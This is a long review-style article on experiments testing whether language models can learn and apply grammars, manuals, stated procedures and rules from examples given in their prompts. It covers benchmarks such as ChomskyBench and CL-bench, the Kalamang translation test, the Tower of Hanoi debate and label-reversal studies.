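Li and colleagues conclude that models use familiar keywords to guess what a command does instead of working it out from the grammar, but their own comparison offers little support for this. When Mimo-V2-flash was given ordinary English keywords in place of invented ones, its structural score rose only from 9.0% to 10.5%, or from 18 to 21 of 200 programs, which could easily be due to chance. Validity rose only from 21.5% to 24.5%, and correct behaviour only from 17.5% to 21.5%. The main test used invented keywords for every model, so it can't show how much the other models would have gained from familiar ones.

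The invented keywords may not have hidden much, because the grammar still labelled its parts in English. From a line such as `LOOP: "v_takv"`, a model could learn that "v_takv" starts a loop. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would do without English clues. Other changes had larger effects on Mimo-V2-flash. Its structural score fell to 4.5% when the language used nested brackets in the style of Lisp, an older programming language, and to 4.0% when the arithmetic and conditions were more complex.

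### Understanding the rules and carrying them out

A model that fails on a long string may have misunderstood the rules, or it may have understood them and made a mistake while applying them. Results on short strings help distinguish these explanations because the notation is the same at any length. GPT-4.1-mini's five-word derivation shows that it understood the rules and how to combine them. But a short string uses only a few rules, so deriving it correctly doesn't show that the model could use the rest.

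Dong, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) that execution is the main problem. Their benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks in which a model must recognise or generate strings, or simulate a simple machine step by step. One task gives the rules of a machine that checks whether a string reads the same backwards, and asks how many steps it takes on "abba", how it finishes and how many marks it makes. o3 did best of the 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. It got every part right in 27.8% of the tasks and answered 56.3% of the individual parts correctly.

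The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rate the failed answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.09 for understanding the terminology but only 3.21 for applying the rules, and the other models also scored higher on terminology than on applying the rules. These ratings are weak evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.1 itself solved only 12.5% of the tasks and may have missed errors in the answers it rated.

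When DeepSeek-V3.1 tried each task 32 times, at least one attempt was correct in 39.1% of the tasks. Most answers had several parts, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the improvement over a single attempt. The model must sometimes have been able to solve a task but failed on most attempts. Taking the most common answer raised the score only to 17.4%, so a user who can't check the answers would gain little from repeated attempts.

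Some of the low scores may also be due to flaws in the questions. The rules for the "abba" task, as printed in the paper, give two different moves for the same state and symbol. A comment beside each move hints at when to use it, but the rules alone don't determine which one to choose. Dong and colleagues report that performance falls strictly as the grammars become more powerful, but o3 scored higher on the harder of two kinds of context-free task (28.6%) than on the simpler kind (20.7%).

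Together, these studies suggest that the stronger models could read a new grammar and apply it correctly on a small scale, but not reliably over many steps. Rewording the rules is unlikely to help such a model much. A prompt that breaks the work into smaller steps, or a tool that does the steps for the model, may help more.

### Letting the model write and run a parser

All four studies had the models work out their answers in text. A model that can run code doesn't have to fill in a chart itself. It can write a short program like this one, in the language Python, and run it:

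```
def belongs(words, pairs, singles):
    n = len(words)
    chart = {}
    for i, word in enumerate(words):
        chart[i, i + 1] = {x for x, y in singles if y == word}
    for size in range(2, n + 1):
        for i in range(n - size + 1):
            k = i + size
            chart[i, k] = {x for j in range(i + 1, k)
                             for x, y, z in pairs
                             if y in chart[i, j] and z in chart[j, k]}
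    return "S" in chart[0, n]
```

`pairs` lists the two-symbol rules, and `singles` lists the rules that produce one word. The program works for any grammar in this form, and an ordinary computer can make the 10 million comparisons for a 50-word string in seconds. Dong and colleagues' own programs solved each of their tasks in under a millisecond, while the models took between 10 seconds and 6 minutes on average.

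With this tool, the model no longer has to write more when the string is longer. It only has to recall a textbook algorithm, copy the rules into the program accurately and read the result. The copying could still go wrong with thousands of rules, given how often GPT-5 picked the wrong word from a long list, but a program that reads the grammar from a file avoids this. The gain would carry over to new strings, longer strings and renamed symbols, but without the program the model would be no better at parsing than before.

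A parser would help less with RoboGrid. It could flag programs that break the grammar so that the model could try again, much as the interpreter did for Claude with Lattice, but it couldn't check whether a valid program follows the instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote valid programs 38.0% of the time, but only about a quarter of these had the right structure. In Filan's Greek exercise, a parser would have been useless unless someone had first written down the rules for accents.

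Dong and colleagues recommend combining models with conventional software, but they didn't test the combination. No published results seem to compare the same models on the same grammar task with and without the ability to run code. Scores for models from late 2026 also seem to be missing. The journal version of RELIC appeared in July 2026, but its results date from spring 2025. Petty and colleagues have released the code that generates their grammars and strings, so anyone with access to a current model could run both tests.

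## Experiments with grammar books, manuals and stated procedures

Researchers wrote the invented grammars so that every rule was explicit and complete. The texts people paste into prompts are usually messier because they are meant for human readers, who can fill in gaps. Tests with a grammar book and with long manuals suggest that models learn a good deal from such texts but miss much of what is written in them.

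### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, so models can have learned very little of it in training. It has a 500-page grammar, which Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used as the basis for a translation test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The test supplies the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test.

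Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the whole book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

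Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the model had learned to translate Kalamang from the grammar. They noted that the test had only 50 sentences in each translation direction, all short and easy, and that the human learner may have picked up Kalamang from the test itself. Google had also asked this learner, who wasn't fluent, to rate the model's translations and their own.

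They objected mainly that nobody had checked which part of the book helped. A grammar explains rules in prose and illustrates them with translated examples. One example in the Kalamang book begins *bal se sorat na*, which translates word for word as "dog, already, fish, eat". Without reading any explanation, a reader can learn several words from it and see that the object comes before the verb.

Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had reported on. They scored the results with chrF++, which also accounts for word order, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

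| Text in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

With the explanations, the model scored about twice as high as it did with no help. But the word list was a ninth as long and helped at least as much, so the model may have benefited mostly from the Kalamang words scattered through the explanations. When translating into English, the model did no better with the whole book than with the examples alone.

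For translation into Kalamang, the whole book had a 3.6-point advantage over the example sentences. Aycock and colleagues attributed this to vocabulary, because scores across all their prompts closely tracked the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. When they formatted the examples more cleanly, with a word-by-word gloss under each sentence, the advantage shrank to 0.7 points.

They also fine-tuned a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the example sentences. Training took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but its score of 28.6 into English was clearly worse than Gemini's.

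A grammar book could worsen translation for languages that Gemini could already translate a little. Without help, Gemini scored 26.6 when translating English into Guarani, a language of Paraguay. Its score fell to 22.2 when it was given a Guarani grammar book, and to 25.8 when it was given only the book's examples.

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues also asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words, as a linguist would. It labelled 45.4% correctly with the examples, 21.0% with the explanations and 40.1% with the whole book. Adding a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order, to the examples gave the best result, 46.1%. That gain of 0.7 points on a test of 447 words is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that models can use grammatical information when it is in the right form.

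GPT-5's success with small synchronous grammars is better evidence that a model can follow stated rules of grammar. But GPT-5 is a newer model, and the rules it was given were complete and mechanical. The Kalamang grammar describes the language for linguists and isn't meant to teach anyone to speak it. Aycock and colleagues therefore showed that one 2024 model gained little from one kind of explanation, which is narrower than their title suggests.

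### CL-bench

*CL-bench* applies the same idea to manuals, laws, game rules and experimental data. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, they invented material, altered real material or chose very obscure sources. One context contains the whole legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. The average input is about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily in any current model's context window.

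Experts also wrote a checklist for each task, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no questions about the answer. GPT-5.1 grades each answer against the checklist, and a task counts as solved only if the model's answer passes every item.

In the first results, published in February 2026, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%. The average for ten models was 17.2%. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, fewer than GPT-5.1. Extra reasoning didn't help much. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% at low effort and 23.7% at high effort.

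These scores make the models look worse at using the documents than they are. In a separate run at medium effort, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but passed 76.0% of the checklist items. If items were independent, a model would have to pass about 96% of them to solve half the tasks. Requiring every item to pass makes sense for a drone's flight plan, where one missing safety step can spoil the whole answer, but a user who asks for a summary of a manual may be content with an answer that fails one item in sixteen.

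The scores also depend on the judge. The CL-bench paper compared GPT-5.1's verdicts with those of two other models and found over 90% agreement. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts also found more than 90% of them accurate. But the best score is 24%, so disagreement over even a few per cent of the tasks can change it considerably. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and no model solved more than 7% of the tasks, with GPT-5.4 itself solving 3.7%. The paper attributes these low scores partly to format errors and partly to stricter judging, so scores from different judges can't go in the same ranking.

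### What models miss in a manual

CL-bench sorts the failed answers by type of error, and one answer can have several. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused it in 61.5% and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. Models with higher scores tended to ignore the context less often, but every model misused it in at least 60% of its failures.

One task shows how these errors combine. The context is the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods to Sector 4 by drone D-998, and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and rightly refused to use the command. But its alternative plan left out the compulsory command that requests permission to use the airspace, and never entered the drone's number or the destination. The answer passed two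 of the four checklist items.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single item, and that about three quarters of those items concerned a local rule about the answer, such as a required label, order or check. In one example, the model is given a long document about event logs and asked to record anomalies. It notices that an event number is missing. The document requires such a gap to be marked with the exact words "Sequence_Gap_Warning", so an answer that reports the gap in other words is wrong. Nothing in the user's request points to this rule. The same was true of 76.7% of the local rules in the benchmark, which a model could find only by reading the surrounding text with the answer's form in mind.

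The researchers tested a remedy that works in four steps:

1. The model reads the document and the task, and lists every requirement the answer must meet.
2. It writes an answer with the list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever failed.

Telling the models to list the local rules raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the judge later checked. Since the models could find nearly all the rules when told to look, much of the gain came from prompting them to use an ability they already had.

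The content of the list evidently mattered, because the gain disappeared when the researchers spent the same amount of computation on general criticism, and scores fell below the starting point when they gave the model a list made for a different task. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come only from the method's extra computation or from the sample lists it shows from other tasks, which might have taught the model what this benchmark's judges look for. But GPT-5.1 still failed more than 70% of the tasks, so knowing the rules was often not enough.

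*Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) still gave this 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. The figure is for GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, and is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The paper uses CL-bench Life, a newer set of 405 tasks based on everyday material, with contexts about twice as long on average as those in CL-bench.

Training can also make a model better at using documents. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions about public documents whose content the researchers had altered, so that it had to rely on the text rather than its memory. The model's score on CL-bench rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for passing a checklist brought it to 24.6%. The training documents didn't come from the benchmark, so the model had become better at learning from new documents in general.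 It scored only 13.8% on CL-bench Life.

### Worked examples of a procedure

If the prompt spells out the procedure as well as the information in a manual, the model only has to follow the steps instead of deciding what to do. Stechly and colleagues tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on a table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The procedure, which works for any number of blocks, is to place the second block on the first, then the third on the second, and so on.

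The researchers gave models such as GPT-4 worked examples with the reasoning written out. Some prompts explained a method for planning problems in general, and others covered only the task of building one stack of blocks. The models improved substantially only when the examples were very close to the test problem, and even then the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. For a person who understood the method, a taller stack would take longer but be no harder to plan. The results were similar on simple tasks outside planning, such as joining the last letters of a list of words.

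Worked examples can also leave out the hard part. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 5 and 9, one answer is (9 − 5) × 2 × 3. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that major models given worked examples matched their style but often got the answer wrong. A neat solution shows the steps that worked but omits the search and its dead ends. The paper makes the related argument that step-by-step examples encourage a model to go straight ahead when it needs to try several paths and turn back.

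Both studies used models that are now old. Many newer models explore and backtrack in their reasoning without being told to, and the next dispute was about these reasoning models.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks N:

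1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the N − 1 disks onto it, again using this procedure.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the total for N disks is 2ᴺ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

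This experiment is a weak test of in-context teaching, though it is often cited as evidence that models can't follow instructions. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models almost certainly knew the algorithm before they saw it in the prompt. The experiment does show that they couldn't carry out the algorithm reliably for hundreds of moves.

Small errors add up, as they do in the A::B puzzle, so such a collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of understanding. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks about 73% of the time, but with eight disks only 8% of the time. Its first mistake will typically come within the first hundred or so moves, roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found the first mistake with ten disks.

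*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. The solution takes 127 moves, and the model got the first 22 right. It then tried to move disk 5 from the first peg to the third, but that disk had been on the third peg since move 16. It continued with illegal moves and, at move 63, stated that it had finished. The model could evidently produce the pattern of moves but failed to keep track of where the disks were.

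### Which replies to Shojaee and colleagues hold

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the experiment mistook a limit on output for a limit on reasoning. This is right for the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, fifteen disks would need over 300,000 tokens, more than those models could write in one reply. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above twelve disks. But the output limit can't explain the failure at eight disks, which need only about 2,500 tokens, because the first mistake there came at around move 40.

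The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study still counted those cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, and the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. In the same study, they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for the solution a few moves at a time.

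*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar result when it let a model see the new position after each move before choosing the next. The model no longer had to remember where the disks were, but its performance collapsed at least as early. So poor memory of the position explains the mistake in the Qwen3-4B transcript but can't fully explain the collapse.

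For the last reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* asked models for a Lua program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models of the time wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. The test was small and preliminary, but the result is easy to believe because the program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. It confirms that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out themselves. That difference hardly matters to a user who just wants the puzzle solved, but it means that Shojaee and colleagues' finding about execution still stands.

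All these puzzle results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so models in late 2026 may do better. Any current model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, because models could already write a program for it in 2025.

### What makes a written description usable

How well models do depends heavily on the type of document. In CL-bench, every model solved over 29% of the tasks that required applying laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved under 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. The laws were new to the models, but their form was familiar, with numbered provisions to look up and apply. Claude's success with Lattice, which looks much like Rust, fits the same pattern.

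Models can struggle even when the subject is familiar. CL-bench's legal advice tasks require them to weigh evidence and work out whose interests are at stake. Models did much worse on these than on applying regulations, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 percentage points lower. Tasks that required finding a pattern in data were harder still, with an average score of 11.8%. A rule stated in the text is easier for a model to use than one it has to infer, so it helps to include the rule in the prompt if the user knows it.

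Examples help most when they carry information that the rules leave out. The Kalamang sentences supplied vocabulary and word order together, in a form the model could copy from. In the RoboGrid experiment, where the grammar was complete, adding examples did not help with deeply nested programs. Stechly and colleagues' results suggest that examples should be similar to the real problems and at least as long.

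Better writing in the prompt helps less when a task is hard because it is long, as the long grammar strings also showed. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, so a model has to get each move right about 99.7% of the time to solve the puzzle even half the time, however clear the description is.

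## Experiments in which the model learns from examples

A user who can't state a rule can often still supply examples of it. Someone who has sorted a thousand support emails by urgency may find it easier to paste in fifty of them than to explain how they decided. If the model then does well on new emails, it may have learned the user's rule, or the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to perform. Several research groups tried to separate these two effects by putting wrong or meaningless answers in the examples.

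### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations. The researchers compared demonstrations that had correct labels with demonstrations that had random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations.

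The models evidently got something else from the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, most of the scores they compared fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. Scores also rose very little after the eighth demonstration. These results fit task recognition, because a few examples are enough to show what the inputs look like and which answers are allowed. But the pairing of inputs with labels sometimes mattered. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

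### Reversed labels

Random labels give a model no consistent rule to learn, but reversed labels do. Here is a prompt of that kind:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | Negative |
| Dull from start to finish. | Positive |
| The best acting I have seen all year. | Negative |
| I wanted my money back. | Positive |
| A delightful surprise. | ? |

The model will answer "Negative" if it has learned the mapping in the examples, but "Positive" if it has only recognised that the task is to classify reviews.

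Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label. They marked answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that reversed every answer would score close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversed examples about three quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing.

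The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but had little effect on large ones. Fine-tuning on instructions improved the smallest version of Google's PaLM by 9.6 points on these meaningless labels. With reversed labels, however, the fine-tuned models never scored below the level of guessing, while a model without that training followed the examples and fell to 31%. Ignoring the reversal may be a sensible response rather than a failure to learn, since the models are meant to help people and reviews labelled this way are probably a mistake.

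### Measuring recognition and learning separately

The terms task recognition and task learning come from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). They measured task recognition by giving the examples random labels, and task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, usually numbers, which they reassigned for every prompt. They tested three families of models on 16 sets of classification questions.

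The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points on recognition after seeing eight randomly labelled examples. Larger models and more examples did not improve this score much, but both raised the scores for learning. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when arbitrary numbers replaced the labels as they did with the real labels. This helps explain why Min and colleagues had found so little learning, since most of their models were small.

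Learning was also slower on harder tasks. When the labels were arbitrary, scores rose more steeply for judging sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Task learning in this sense is fairly modest. A model that infers that "foo" means a bad review has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition. An experiment by Wei, Lu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They labeled lists of numbers by whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above a threshold. Large models did better than chance, and they could not have got the weights from any familiar category.

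It isn't clear how large a model has to be to learn reversed labels from examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B got 92.5% of one set of film reviews right with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones, so it followed neither the usual rule nor the reversed one consistently. However, the prompt still included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review, which contradicted the reversed examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned reversed labels.

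### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

Early experiments used few demonstrations partly because context windows were short. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) used up to 8,192 demonstrations in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted a million tokens. With enough demonstrations, the model was nearly as accurate on reversed labels as on ordinary ones. It also learned rules for classifying long lists of numbers.

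Gemini beat Google Translate in Kurdish and Tamil after about 1,000 examples, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds*. But Gemini's news summaries got worse after about 50 examples and sometimes contained made-up dates and figures.

At least part of the improvement on reasoning problems was elicitation, meaning that the prompt brought out methods the model already had. Agarwal and colleagues found that prompts containing only problems, with no solutions, could also be quite effective, even though such prompts can't show the model how to solve the problems.

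The gains were often large for images. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro classified satellite photographs 38 points more accurately with the number of examples that worked best than with none. Ten examples gave it only about 7 of those points. But it gained little on a dataset about drugs, where it did best with 40 examples and its scores varied a lot.

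Later studies agree that more examples can help, but many of them find that the benefit ends early:

- *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that translation for languages with little training data stopped improving much after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Some scores fell as the prompt approached the model's maximum length.
- *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on algebra tasks levelled off at around 10 examples and usually declined after 50.
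- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, with a sharp drop after 900 examples.

Evidently, no single number of examples suits every task. The finding that examples can overcome habits from training has held up better. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports it for models that read images, in tests with at most 32 examples.

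### De Wynter's nine formal tasks

Tests on film reviews and translation can't show clearly what a model learned from its prompt, because its training data contained so much similar material. So De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on artificial tasks with as little natural language as possible. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 demonstrations.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Best average accuracy |
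|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% |
| Hamiltonian path | Does a path visit every point of a network exactly once? | 89% |
| Vending machine, checking | Is the stated final balance correct? | 81% |
| Parity | Does a string of 0s and 1s have an even number of 0s? | 80% |
| Maze, completing | Do these moves connect two parts of a path? | 77% |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into another? | 73% |
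| Maze, solving | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63% |
| Reversal | Is the second string the first one backwards? | 61% |
| Vending machine, computing | What is the final balance? | 16% |

The figures are averages across the models, using whichever prompt and number of examples worked best. The highest possible score was 95%, because de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items to detect memorised answers. Guessing would score about 50% on every task except the last.

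Seven of the nine tasks had their best average with 50 or 100 examples, far more than the eight that seemed to be enough for Min and colleagues. Some of the gain from more examples came from learning the answer format. On the maze-completion task, models given two examples and no instructions averaged 9%. Guessing would score 50%, so many of their answers must have been counted as errors because they were in the wrong form. With 100 examples they reached 77%, but only the rise from 50% to 77% is good evidence that they had learned anything about mazes.

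De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low but came close to that of normal prompts as the number of examples grew, so the models were learning mainly from the examples. Adding a formal definition of the task made little difference on average. GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 58% with the definition and 56% with an ordinary description. These averages cover prompts with 0 to 100 examples, so the definition could have helped more when there were few examples.

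### Test cases that differ from the examples

A program generated the data for each task, and de Wynter changed the program's probabilities to produce five test sets. One resembled the examples, and the other four differed from them increasingly. In the maze tasks, for instance, the mazes could change in size.

Accuracy fell as the test sets became less like the examples. The fitted slope was −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts and about −0.4 or −0.5 for most others. These declines are small, although De Wynter calls the models brittle. Even if the slope is the loss from each test set to the next, chain-of-thought prompts lost about 6 points in total, and GPT-4o, the worst affected model, lost about 11. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best result on four of the nine tasks, so a user would often do better with them despite the steeper decline.

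### Different scores on similar tasks

De Wynter also argues that a model that really learned from examples should do about equally well on closely related tasks. Pattern matching and maze solving both need only a finite-state machine, which reads its input once and stores only its current state, but their best averages were 31 points apart. Reversal and stack tasks both need a machine with extra memory, and their best averages were 12 points apart.

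These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because two tasks can need the same type of machine and differ greatly in difficulty. To find "abcabb", a machine only has to remember how much of that pattern it has just seen. To follow a path through a maze, it has to keep track of its position and the walls around it. A person would also find the maze harder, and that wouldn't show that the person hadn't learned.

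De Wynter also compared the language models with simple machine-learning methods, which beat the models' average on parity, reversal and checking the vending machine. On parity, a small neural network scored 95%, against 80% for the language models. But the simple methods were trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models were given at most 100.

These models learned some rules from examples and failed at others, but the results don't establish a general limit. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, expecting them to do better but to have the same kinds of weakness.

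### Learning a map and using it

A model may also learn something from its context without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this by placing unrelated words on a hidden grid, like this smaller one:

```
apple   lamp    river
chair   stone   cloud
piano   bread   glove
```

Words are arranged in a grid that the model is not shown. The prompt contains only a long walk through the grid, written as a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, such as "apple, lamp, stone, chair, piano". It then gives examples of a rule, such as "apple → piano" and "lamp → bread", and the model has to complete "river →". The rule is to move two steps down the grid, so the answer is "glove". A model can get this right if it has inferred the grid from the walk.

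As the walk got longer, four open models formed a kind of map, in which words close together on the grid had similar vectors inside the model. The models could continue the walk correctly if they did so immediately, but they did much worse when the request for the next word came after the walk. They also struggled with the "two steps down" task. On a 4-by-4 grid they got about 40% right, but some scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word.

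Lepori and colleagues then tested the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models solved practically every case when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they had no trouble learning "two steps down" from examples. But they couldn't reliably reconstruct the grid from a walk and then use it.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of example helps. Each of their demonstrations was a complete case, with its own walk, its own examples of the rule and its own answer. The words were in different places every time, so no demonstration revealed the grid in the final question. These demonstrations raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. In three Qwen3 models, tested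 with up to 32 demonstrations, the gains gradually levelled off. The demonstrations helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

The researchers could read the map from the models' internal vectors about equally well with or without the demonstrations, so the demonstrations didn't improve the map. But removing the map from those vectors hurt performance more when demonstrations were present, so the models were relying on it more. This is closer to drawing out an existing ability than to learning a new one. It also suggests that it helps to give a model whole worked cases, including the raw material, instead of only questions and answers. Matsutani and colleagues report that doing so also improved results on visual puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello.

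### Examples and frequencies

Sometimes a user wants new data that resembles the examples as a group, such as invented bank records for testing software. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked two 7-billion-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to write records like those in three real tables. They compared how often each value occurred in the real and generated records, using the total variation distance:

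distance = ½ × sum over all values of |real share − generated share|

If 70% of real customers are married and 30% are single, but the customers the model generates are 50% married and 50% single, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no category appears in both the real and generated data.

Ten examples greatly improved the numerical columns, with Qwen's average distance falling from about 0.5 to about 0.2. Columns with many categories improved much less, and all eight columns with 12 or more categories still had a distance above 0.2 after 100 examples. The paper calls this "categorical prior lock-in" and attributes it to the models keeping to the frequencies they learned in training.

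The worst column had 494 occupations, and Qwen's distance there was 0.99 with 10 examples and 0.83 with 100. This isn't a fair test of habits from training, because 100 records can include at most 100 of the occupations and the prompt didn't list the rest. Even a model that used only the occupations it had seen would have had a distance of at least 0.25. The months in a table of bank customers are better evidence for lock-in, because the prompt listed all 12 and the distance was still 0.38 for Qwen and 0.58 for Mistral.

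Qwen's average distance for the categories in the credit-card table hardly changed between 0 and 10 examples, but it then fell from 0.61 to 0.38 by 100. The examples were working slowly, so "lock-in" is too strong a name for what happened. The study ended before it was clear where the improvement would stop. Fine-tuning did considerably better, although it used far more records.

### Combining two skills

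If a task combines two skills, it seems natural to give examples of each. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that this can make a model worse. They used made-up symbols for simple operations on words:

| Skill | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each word with its opposite | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swap the words | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
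| Do both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |

To solve `* Rich Humble #`, a model has to find the opposites, "Poor Proud", and then swap them to get "Proud Poor".

The researchers tested 12 open models on nine such combinations. Examples of the combined task helped, as expected, but accuracy usually fell with more examples of each separate skill. One Llama model with 13 billion weights lost 7.5 points on average when the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30.

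With more examples of opposites in the prompt, the models more often answered wrongly by finding the opposites and stopping there. They seemed to match the question to whichever kind of example was most common, instead of treating the separate examples as steps in a longer procedure. The Bayesian account would predict this, since every example of a simple task is evidence that the simple task is the one wanted.

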